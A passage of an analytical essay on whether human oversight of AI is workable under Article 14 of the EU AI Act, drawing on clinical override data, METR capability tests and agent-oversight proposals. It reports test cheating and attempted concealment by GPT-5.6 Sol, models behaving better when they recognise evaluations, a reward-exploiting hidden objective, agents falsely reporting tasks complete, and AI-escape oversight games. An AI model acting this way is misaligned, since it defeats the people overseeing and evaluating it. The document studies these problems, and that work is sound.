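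The nurse could also become more cautious about overriding the system. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) models a person aided by a classifier, and finds that the best threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and on the classifier's output. A person should require more evidence to contradict a good system than to agree with it. If the nurse kept her present sensitivity and chose the best threshold for a 98 per cent system, she would override about 9 per cent of its wrong answers and 0.1 per cent of its right ones. Over 1,000 patients, she would correct nearly two wrong answers and replace one right answer with a wrong one. An overseer who always used the best threshold would never make results worse on average, but as the system improved she would soon have almost nothing to contribute.

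All of these figures depend on agreement about what counts as an error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker extend the approach to unfair outputs, for which someone must first choose a standard of fairness. A hiring system could be right 98 per cent of the time about who will be productive but much less often about whom it would be fair to reject.

### Evidence from clinics

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a result equivalent to the inequality. If the AI is more accurate than the person, and the final decision always keeps an answer they agree on, the two together are more accurate than either alone exactly when the person's overrides are more often right than wrong. The paper compares this result with data from seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The ratios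 below are calculated from the published counts, where an override is any final decision that differs from the AI's answer.

| Task | AI right | Wrong answers overridden (*h*) | Right answers overridden (*f*) | *h*/*f* | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 80% | 66% | 20% | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 70% | 29% | 17% | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 83% | 49% | 16% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
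| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 81% | 39% | 10% | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 80% | 63% | 10% | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 73% | 42% | 5% | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 86% | 11% | 7.7 | 3.5 |

In the first four studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians working alone, and their overrides made its results worse. In the other three, the clinicians were at least slightly more accurate than the AI, and their overrides improved its results. None of these systems was right more than 83 per cent of the time, and five of the seven were simulations. No group of clinicians in the table came close to the ratio of 49 needed for a system that is right 98 per cent of the time, though some individuals may have done better than their group's average.

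Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The knee MRI figures don't fit that explanation well. Those radiologists rejected 66 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, a far higher share than the endoscopists who outperformed their system on colorectal lesions. The radiologists did worse overall because they also rejected a fifth of the AI's right answers. Urging them to be more independent would probably have made their results worse.

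### Finding the cases that need a human

An overseer might use a system's confidence to decide which outputs to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were each right 66 per cent of the time, and found that people gained more from those whose confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) applied the idea to 1,918 fact-checking examples by giving people only those on which the AI had low confidence. On these examples, people were more accurate than the AI that assisted them.

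A broader test had less success. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave questions on general knowledge, long texts and deception to more than 420 people and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model was right 68.9 per cent of the time, while the majority answer among the people who took each question was right 49.9 per cent of the time. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so even a perfect method of choosing between them could not have exceeded about 78 per cent.

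The best actual method, which used both sides' confidence, reached 69.3 per cent, but the study was far too small to distinguish the 0.4-point gain from chance. The main obstacle was that the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at identifying its errors.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers on the questions where it was least confident. People improved by 17.4 points where the model was right, but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. The participants were not experts, and a doctor might do better on medical questions.

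One hopeful pattern was that people and the model made different kinds of mistake. In one set of deception tasks, people noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model noticed sabotage hidden in routine operations. An overseer who knew this could concentrate on suspicious behaviour of the everyday kind, even without a useful confidence score. But *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) found that people's errors became more like the model's once they had its help, so this kind of help reduces the difference that makes a second opinion valuable.

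### Rare, unfamiliar and misplaced errors

The nurse's improvement in the last row of the first table depends on errors that are frequent enough, look wrong to her, and occur where she is looking.

At 99.9 per cent accuracy and 40 patients a night, the system makes one error every 25 nights. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a study of language models, summarises the well-documented finding that people detect a signal less well as it becomes rarer and as they monitor for longer. The nurse's *h* is therefore likely to fall as the required ratio rises. In the programming experiment *Looks Fine to Me*, participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task had come in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a success can quickly make an overseer less attentive.

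Good oversight is also hard to demonstrate when errors are rare. If the system is right 99.9 per cent of the time, even a nurse who catches every error will lower overall accuracy if she wrongly overrides more than about one correct answer in 1,000. To be 95 per cent confident that she stays below that rate, a hospital would have to watch her handle about 3,000 correct answers without a single wrong override.

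Unfamiliar errors reduce her selectivity. If a wrong answer looks the same to her as a right one, she overrides both equally often, so *h*/*f* is 1 and her overrides do harm whenever the system is right more than half the time. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives reasons to expect such errors in research done by AI agents. The agents' mistakes may not resemble human ones, and training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to its judges. An agent's error also may not be visible in the final result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone cannot reliably catch such errors, so people need to supervise agents while they work.

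The system's errors can also shift to a different group of patients. If an update fixes the weakness with small children but introduces 20 errors among elderly patients, a nurse who still watches only the 50 children corrects no errors and changes 2 right answers to wrong ones. She does little harm, but the hospital wrongly believes it has a safeguard. The same happens when nobody has identified the group on which the system is weak.

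### A growing gap between overseer and system

So far, the nurse's ability has stayed fixed while the system improved. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies how the chance of successful oversight changes with the gap in general ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. The study used 14 language models rather than people, and had them play against one another as either a "Guard" trying to maintain oversight or a "Houdini" trying to defeat it.

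Engels and colleagues measured general ability by Elo, a rating system from chess, using scores from a website where people compare chatbots' answers. With a gap of 400 points, people would be expected to prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven. The researchers then calculated how well each model did in each role and fitted lines relating that performance to the model's general score.

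| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help a group of villagers identify a hidden killer by discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Recognise a program with a deliberately hidden fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

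The result for debate looks much better than it is, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. The estimates also assume the best available chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

A weaker overseer's disadvantage varies from game to game. In debate, greater ability helped judges but not debaters, while in the code game it helped attackers more than defenders. Stronger attackers were better only at producing a hidden fault that worked, and their working faults were no harder to detect. The design of the oversight task may therefore matter as much as the size of the gap in ability.

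The exact percentages deserve little weight. The 14 models' general scores span only 274 points, so the figures for a 400-point gap extrapolate beyond the data. The models date from early 2025 or before, the games are simple, and the researchers prompted the Houdinis to misbehave. A triage system does not try to hide its errors, and a nurse can touch a patient's forehead, which no Guard could do. Still, the work of Engels and colleagues gives a reason not to assume that *h* stays fixed as *p* rises, because a more capable system may also make mistakes that are harder to catch.

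*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about people from theory alone. In its model, a person and an AI working together can outperform either one alone only when the AI's ability is within a certain range. Above a threshold, bypassing the person gives better results. That threshold is lower when the person and the AI rely on more of the same information.

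### Is human oversight still possible?

In their *New Biotechnology* editorial *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?*, Holzinger, Zatloukal and Müller (2024) argue that the complexity of large neural networks and generative AI undermines people's ability to understand these systems and make decisions about them. They see limits in explainable AI, in keeping a person in the decision process, and in regulation. They conclude that complete oversight may no longer be viable in some contexts, but that well-chosen human interventions can still preserve accountability and safety.

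Their conclusion is sound, but complexity is only part of the reason. A nurse who understood every step of a simple scoring formula could still make its results worse by overriding it freely, if the formula were right 98 per cent of the time. Oversight is difficult when overseers cannot tell which outputs are wrong, and opacity is only one cause of that.

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) points out that regulation can guarantee that someone is able to intervene, but not that the person can still tell whether intervention is warranted. It criticises the AI Act for largely assuming a stable relationship between human competence and machine capability. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* also finds problematic assumptions about human judgement in the Act, but still considers oversight a necessary safeguard. Wilson and colleagues want anyone who claims that a human is "in the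 loop" to state what effect that person has and provide evidence for it. Reporting the ratio *h*/*f* would be a good start.

Gaube and colleagues give the most useful reply, although they too accept that oversight may sometimes be beyond human ability. They distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which people study a system's results over days or weeks and then change the system or the way others use it. The nurse's difficulty is with real-time oversight. Someone who reviews 5,000 past cases can use the diagnoses that doctors eventually reached. If the system is 98 per cent accurate, there will be about 100 errors, and if they all fall among 250 small children, the reviewer will find the pattern simply by comparing error rates across ages. The reviewer can then tell the nurse where to look for errors, without being better than the system at judging a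 single patient. This works only if someone eventually learns the right answers, which usually happens in a hospital but often doesn't after a military strike.

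## When no one can measure a system's limits

An overseer can learn a system's limits from instructions, warnings and training only if the developer has found those limits in testing. Testing a model that ranks patients by pulse, age and complaint is laborious but well understood. Testing has become much less dependable for the large general-purpose models that other companies now build into their products.

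### Tests that run out

METR, an American non-profit, runs some of the best-known tests of what AI models can do on their own. It reports a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task that METR expects the model to complete half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

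One reason is a shortage of hard tasks. In January, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or longer. Once a model can do most of those, little remains to distinguish it from a much better one. Another reason is that the human times for long tasks are more often guessed than measured, as Ajeya Cotra of METR explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

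The trend in time horizons is known with more certainty than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent however it treated the human completion times. But a systematic error in those times, as large as the usual difference between two people, would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That uncertainty matters less to forecasters, who rely on the trend, than to an overseer, who needs the horizon of a particular model.

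Scoring also became a problem in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
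| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Leaving out the attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR still judged, from other test results and the general trend, that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That judgement is reasonable, but it is an expert's rough estimate of where the model stands, and an overseer could not use it to identify which tasks the model fails.

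Even a precise horizon would be a poor guide for an overseer, because few people would put a system in charge of anything important if it failed half the time. In simplified form, METR's curve gives the chance of success on a task of length *t* as

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 1, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on four-hour tasks, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon. It would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. Long tasks have the opposite problem. A model that succeeded once at each of the 31 longest tasks could still have a failure rate of up to about 9 per cent, and showing that the rate was below 1 per cent would take about 300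 such tasks without a single failure.

Horizons also differ between kinds of work. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. A hospital therefore can't infer from a model's performance in programming how well it will navigate a patient's chart on screen.

METR has since extended the tests. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report by The Information, says that recent models can finish tasks of about one working week and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a test set whose longest tasks are eight times as long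 as those today's best model can finish would stay hard enough for about eleven months, much less than the length of a typical hospital contract.

The update also included tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. These tests revealed a clear limit, but only because experts read and scored the results. Expert scoring is slow, and it works only while the experts are better judges than the model.

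When tests are too easy to measure a system's limits, they mostly leave overseers not knowing what else it can do. The nurse loses little by not knowing how well her triage model would handle problems harder than hers. That knowledge matters more to someone overseeing an agent with access to a hospital's network, because they might rely on the agent being unable to get around a restriction.

### Behaviour under test

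A test can also mislead if the system behaves differently once the test is over. Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. The term means only that something in the situation signals a test and the model's behaviour changes in response. It need not imply that the model is conscious.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, trained models to avoid covert actions, such as deliberately withholding information that matters to a task. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be under evaluation. When the researchers varied whether models took the situation for a test, the models acted covertly less often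 when they did than when they did not. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

An invented example shows how far a result could mislead. Suppose a model withholds information in a share *r* of real cases, recognises a share *a* of tests, and behaves perfectly in every test it recognises. The test will then show a rate of

*r*(1 − *a*).

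If *r* is 10 per cent and *a* is 80 per cent, the test shows 2 per cent. If the next version recognises 95 per cent of tests, the test shows 0.5 per cent. The provider could honestly report a fourfold improvement to the hospital, although nothing had changed for patients.

METR encountered a version of this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI also reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was somewhat reassured that these faults were visible enough to catch. It said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer of them, because those models might have learned to evade detection. A clean result could therefore mean that a model has improved or that it hides its faults better, and METR said that testing before release cannot settle which. Settling this would require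 deep access to the developer's internal systems.

To estimate *a*, researchers have mostly relied on what models write while working towards an answer. METR praised OpenAI for not training its models against this written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on them to conceal their intentions. But in September 2026, OpenAI said its newest model's reasoning was becoming harder to read. If that continues, researchers will lose the easiest way to tell whether a model that produced a good result thought it was being tested.

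This affects products built on large language models, whose test results are also the hardest to interpret for other reasons. It does not affect a simple triage formula, which cannot distinguish a test patient from a real one.

### Results that outsiders cannot see

Sometimes a measurement exists but the people who need it cannot check it. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that the company's models were improving at nearly twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,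 on the ground that it could help other developers. The public therefore has to trust METR for much of the result.

That study was about the pace of research, so the redactions don't conceal the limits of any product a hospital might buy. But outsiders who test for limits work under similar terms. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that companies choose how much access to give these evaluators. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR said it changed no conclusions as a result, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

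### How a general-purpose model comes under Article 14

Under the AI Act, a *general-purpose AI model* is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, not to models as such, so it covers a general-purpose model only when someone builds it into a high-risk system.

Suppose a software company builds a triage agent on another firm's language model. The agent reads patients' records, questions them through a tablet, orders blood tests and updates their ranking throughout the night. Nannini and colleagues explain that the law regulates the model and the agent separately. The model's developer has duties under the Act's chapter on general-purpose models. The software company is the provider of a high-risk system and has to meet Article 14, although it did not train the model that performs most of the agent's tasks. If the hospital itself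 set a general office assistant to rank patients, the hospital would be the provider under Article 25.

The Act does not define "agent", and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most agents are AI systems but not necessarily high-risk ones. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk because of its purpose, while one that answers customers' questions usually is not, unless it feeds into something like a credit decision.

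Under this division, the software company must enable the nurse to understand the agent's relevant limits, but many of those limits come from a model that only the developer has studied closely. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen existing information gaps between model developers, system providers and deployers. The company can and should test the finished agent on patients' records, but it cannot easily find out whether the model behaves differently when tested, because it may have no access to the model's internals.

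### Does Article 14 assume that someone can follow an agent?

Gardhouse and colleagues call the Act ill-suited to overseeing agents. Nannini and colleagues go further, concluding that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. Drift means that an agent's behaviour changes while it is in use, for instance because it accumulates memories of earlier cases. If nobody can trace the changes, the provider's instructions will gradually no longer describe the agent accurately.

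Both objections stem from a suspicion that Article 14 assumes a person can understand the system's behaviour in real time. The abilities in paragraph 4 help only if a person can notice a problem in time to act. The triage agent might take several hundred small steps, each harmless on its own, between two visible changes to the ranking.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain why closer monitoring would not help. Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. Reviewing thirty items at two minutes each would take her the whole hour, and she might as well write the replies herself. If she looked only at overall patterns, she could easily miss the agent sending a confidential draft to a journalist.

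The word "relevant" weakens the objection. The nurse needs to know only what bears on triage, not everything the underlying model can do, so she can oversee it before anyone has settled its horizon in programming. But paragraph 4 covers *capacities* as well as limitations, and each tool the provider connects makes more capacities relevant. An ability to extract hidden files doesn't matter in a model that can only produce a ranking, but the overseer should know about it in an agent with access to the hospital's records.

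Which limits are relevant also depends on the setting. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office shop. The first attempt lost money. The second, with better models and oversight tools, went much better in Anthropic's own offices. But at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same improved system lost over 1,000 dollars, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. If a provider had tested only in its own offices, its list of limits would have been accurate for that setting but of little use to the newspaper.

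The phrase "appropriate and proportionate" allows more flexibility. Article 14 does not require the nurse to follow every step. She could let the agent ask questions and order blood tests unwatched, because an unnecessary blood test does little harm, and focus on changes that move somebody down the list. But a provider could not argue that real-time oversight is disproportionate simply because the agent is fast and independent. Paragraph 3 ties oversight to the system's level of autonomy, so greater autonomy is a reason for stronger measures.

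Baum and colleagues propose that people exercise much of their oversight before the agent acts. People would set rules, limits and conditions under which the agent must hand over to a human, then inspect the records and revise the rules. For the triage agent, one rule might be never to move a small child down the list without asking the nurse. They say this is arguably in line with Article 14, and it is the best answer to the problem of speed. They also warn that the rules may be incomplete, that the system may not receive them as intended or may not follow them, and that the inspection may miss what happened.

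Writing good rules still requires knowing a system's limits. The rule about children exists because someone found the weakness with children. "Ask when unsure" doesn't remove this need, because it fails with a model that is as confident when wrong as when right, as GPT-5-mini was in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. Proportionality can determine how often the nurse looks at the ranking, but she still won't know which changes to check if the provider doesn't know either.

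The objection that people cannot follow an agent in real time therefore defeats only a requirement to watch every step, and Article 14 can be read as not requiring that. It does not show that agents in general cannot comply. An agent with a fixed set of tools, a record of its actions and a known list of failures could comply, perhaps with most of the oversight done beforehand. An agent whose important limits are unknown, or change without leaving a trace, could not comply, even with the flexibility that the words "properly" and "duly" give the article.

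### Opaque weapons in a bounded area

The weapons debate includes a way to foresee a system's effects without knowing how it works or even how often it fails. A ship at sea might carry a defence system with four interceptors, whose targets are picked by an opaque network for which nobody has a reliable error rate. If the only aircraft or vessels within the interceptors' range are the attacker's, the commander can still anticipate the worst case, which is that all four miss.

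More generally, if a weapon has *n* warheads and *m* is the largest number of civilians within the blast of any point it can reach, the weapon can directly harm at most *n* × *m* civilians. At sea, *m* may be zero, whatever mistakes the software makes. Over a market town where up to 50 civilians may stand within one blast, the bound for four warheads is 200, which is correct but useless for deciding whether an attack is proportionate. To decide that, the commander would need the missing measurements of how the software chooses among vehicles.

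The argument also works only if the boundary holds when the software fails. A weapon with fuel for three kilometres will not fly thirty, whatever its network computes. But if a weapon's only boundary is a set of coordinates in its own navigation software, the commander would be relying on the untested part of the system to contain its own errors, and jamming, a fault or an update could remove the boundary and cause the error at the same time.

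Time and contact with other systems weaken the bound too. A fishing boat can enter the area after launch. An enemy that learns what triggers the weapon can try to set it off. If the software passes its targets to other units, *n* is no longer four, because it now includes whatever those units carry. An agent that plans strikes across a whole theatre has no natural boundary of this kind, and neither does a civilian agent that can send messages, change records and start other programs. Confining such an agent means restricting its permissions, and something other than the agent has to enforce the restrictions.

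### Interpretability and narrower uses

Opacity may not be permanent. *Interpretability* research tries to explain a network's behaviour from the computations inside it. If it worked well, engineers could find faults that their tests missed, such as the tank detector's reliance on the weather.

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) provides some of the best evidence. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the objective. Three found it, using methods that included interpretability tools, attempts to provoke revealing behaviour and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only question the model from outside, did not find it.

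This shows that specialists can find a limitation that ordinary use would not reveal. The task was easier than a real one in an important respect, because the teams were looking for something someone had planted. The hospital and a software company that rents a model over the internet are both in the same position as the fourth team. Interpretability helps them only if the developer does the analysis and shares the results.

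The methods are also far from complete. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that Anthropic's method for tracing a model's internal steps gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. A partial explanation can add a fault to the list of known weaknesses, but it cannot show that the list is complete.

Using a system more narrowly is a more immediate remedy, because it is easier to measure a system on one job than on everything it can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents used by its own staff succeeded without help 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 per cent at launching them, and 25 per cent at writing certain code for running models. Someone overseeing those agents would learn much more from these three numbers than from a time horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer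 Ramez Naam argues from such data that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks greatly overstate what agents manage in real research. His evidence comes from two companies' internal work, but it supports measuring a system where it will be used.

METR's own data suggest how much a deployer could gain by narrowing an agent's tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded about half the time overall. It succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A deployer who could recognise the first group in advance, and used the agent only for those tasks, would have a far more reliable tool. Even tasks in that group may sometimes fail, because METR typically runs each task only six times, and an agent with a 90 per cent chance of success would pass all six runs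 about half the time.

The larger problem is that measurements go out of date. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 23 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours in March 2026 and at 46 per cent in October. By October, an overseer trained in March would have distrusted much sound work. A rising average can also hide new failures in cases where the older version was reliable. The update that fixed the weakness with children, for example, introduced one with elderly patients. A hospital that limits its agent to one well-tested job still has to keep the tested version running, or have the provider test each new version before the nurse sees it.

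## Five ways to keep the duties satisfiable

A hospital cannot pass on knowledge that the provider never had, and a nurse who is wrong more often than a system cannot reliably check it. Lawmakers who want to keep a comprehension requirement under these conditions can restrict which systems people use, change who has to understand them, or require less understanding. The five proposals below do this in different ways, and some people support more than one.

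### Forbidding use without understanding

The simplest proposal is to leave the requirement as it is and forbid any system that overseers cannot understand well enough to meet it. The Red Cross takes this approach in calling for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Kwik and van Engers likewise argued that a system too opaque for its deployer to understand cannot lawfully be used.

Baum and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about high-risk AI agents, on moral rather than legal grounds. They think the people responsible for an agent must be able to express its rules as reasons, compare its actions with those rules, and revise the rules so that its behaviour changes. If today's agents do not allow this, organisations should, in their view, postpone using them rather than lower the standard. They doubt that today's agents meet it, citing a study in which researchers probed live agents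 for weaknesses and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. In some cases, agents reported completing tasks when the state of the computer showed they had not. Baum and colleagues leave open whether using such agents would also breach Article 14.

A ban does harm when the system is safer than the people it would replace. Suppose the triage system seriously misjudges four patients a day, while nurses using a conventional scale misjudged six. If the hospital gives up the system because its staff don't understand it well enough to predict which four patients it will misjudge, the nurses will misjudge two more patients a day than the system would have, or 730 a year. The hospital would find it hard to justify that decision to those patients.

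Supporters of a ban can reply that the hospital knows the system's average only under the conditions in which it was measured. Suppose an update introduces a fault that adds 20 errors a day. On a normal day, the system makes two fewer errors than the nurses would, but on a faulty day it makes 18 more. If the fault lasts for more than about 36 days in a year, the hospital would have done better without the system. The argument from safety therefore depends on someone noticing such a fault within about five weeks. A hospital could probably do so if it later learns its patients' diagnoses, but an army that seldom finds out whom it has hit might not notice in time.

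A ban is therefore too strict when people know how often a system fails and would notice if that rate changed, even if they do not know which cases it gets wrong. A ban is much easier to defend when nobody knows the failure rate, because then nobody can claim that the system is safer than people.

### Confining the system until its effects are foreseeable

Another way is to restrict a system's tasks, area, duration or powers until a person can foresee the worst it could do. The overseer then has to know what the limits are, what could happen within them, and what keeps the system within them, but does not need to understand each output. The Red Cross wants limits on autonomous weapons' targets partly for this reason. Some of the accounts of meaningful human control that Kwik collected also allow commanders to compensate for poor understanding by keeping the area small and the time short.

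For AI agents, Baum and colleagues propose "authorisation boundaries", which specify the actions, tools, data and contacts an agent may use. An organisation can train the agent to respect these boundaries, build restrictions into its software, or impose them from outside, for instance by blocking certain network connections. Baum and colleagues treat these methods as complementary. Outside restrictions especially help an overseer who does not know the agent's limits, because they do not depend on the agent behaving as expected.

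Limits on single actions can still allow a great deal of harm in total. In Baum and colleagues' example, the research leader's agent sometimes forwards an unpublished manuscript, each time for a good reason, but after half a dozen messages the confidential work has spread further than she would have allowed. Similarly, a triage agent that can move a patient down only three places at a time can move him down thirty places in ten moves, so the hospital needs to cap the total as well as each move.

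Confining a system can make it much less useful. A weapon that may operate only on the open sea cannot defend a town, and an agent that has to ask before every message saves its user little time. The loss depends on which actions the limits affect. Suppose the triage agent takes 400 actions a night, of which 12 move a patient down the list. Approving all 400 at two minutes each would take the nurse more than 13 hours. Approving only the 12 would take 24 minutes and leave 97 per cent of the actions automatic.

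Confinement works only if people can identify the dangerous actions beforehand. The rule in the example would miss a man whom the agent ranked low on arrival and then left there. If much of the harm comes from such omissions, the hospital has to require more approvals, each of which makes the agent less useful. Confinement therefore suits systems whose serious mistakes require a recognisable action, such as firing a weapon or deleting a record.

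### Moving understanding earlier and spreading it over institutions

Some scholars think it is a mistake to rely so heavily on one well-informed person at the end of the process. Green (2021) would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard for government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. It could adopt the algorithm only after the public reviewed and approved these justifications through a democratic process.

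Under this proposal, before buying triage software, a public hospital would have to show that nurses catch its mistakes, perhaps with a seeded-error test. This puts the burden of proof on the institution that wants the software, while it can still decline to buy it. The proposal would be hard to extend to weapons, because armed forces would want to keep the evidence secret.

The legal scholar Johann Laux builds on Green's approach with "institutionalised distrust", an idea from democratic theory. Elections, courts and divided powers exist partly because citizens do not fully trust those who govern them, and these safeguards give citizens better reasons to trust the government as a whole. Laux would design oversight the same way, assuming that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. His six principles are justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited powers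 for each institution, legal accountability and transparency.

For example, Laux suggests periodical mandates, under which auditors rotate, because an auditor who hopes that a company will hire her again may hesitate to criticise its system. But each new auditor has less experience of the system, so Laux would also require a minimum level of competence.

The number of reviewers also involves a trade-off. Laux thinks two people are too few to gain much from pooling their judgement, and that the AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches should add a third if its purpose is greater competence. Suppose each reviewer independently accepts 20 per cent of false matches and rejects 20 per cent of true ones. If two reviewers must agree, they accept 4 per cent of false matches but reject 36 per cent of true ones. If three decide by majority, both figures are about 10 per cent. The third reviewer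 helps the police find more of the people they are looking for, but more innocent people are wrongly identified.

Spreading oversight also lets people specialise. A nurse needs to know medicine and how to use the system, while an auditor looking for bias in thousands of rankings may need statistics more than medical training. Gaube and colleagues add compliance oversight to the real-time and systemic kinds. In their example of a system that detects bleeding in head scans, a radiologist corrects individual reports, a senior radiologist audits decisions, and safety officers watch for changes in the system's performance. A compliance officer can require changes if the hospital fails to meet its legal or contractual obligations.

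Automation bias is another reason to look beyond the individual overseer. The AI Act requires providers to make overseers aware of it, but Laux and Ruschemeier find that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes. A provider can warn the nurse that she may follow the ranking too readily, but only the hospital can give her fewer patients or more time.

#### Anticipatory oversight of agents

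Baum and colleagues develop the "earlier" part of the proposal as anticipatory oversight, in which people set rules for an agent beforehand and revise them after examining what it did. They call the whole set of instructions a normative agenda. It includes boundaries, conditions for handing over to a human, the agent's purposes, and the values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case.

Their example of a research leader shows why the later examination is needed. Her agent declines meetings on her behalf, and each refusal is sensible on its own because the slot is taken or the subject seems minor. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She would never have chosen this pattern, and she could not have seen it in any single refusal. Once she sees it, she can give supervision a higher priority. A manager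 with a human assistant might have settled the matter in conversation, or relied on the assistant to know that students matter. Baum and colleagues argue that people cannot rely on an AI agent to pick up such commitments, so they have to spell them out.

The person who writes the agenda therefore needs to anticipate the agent's effects and know enough about its limits to decide when it should ask for help. She does not have to read or check most of its outputs as they appear.

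Moving understanding elsewhere may leave the person at the point of decision with none. Baum and Laux acknowledge that oversight in advance or in a later review shapes the process as a whole but cannot correct an individual decision. If the agent misjudges a man having a heart attack tonight, a better rule next week won't help him. Baum and colleagues also admit that agendas and inspection records can become "oversight theatre", which satisfies regulators without changing what the agent does. They say their framework makes this easier to recognise but does not prevent it.

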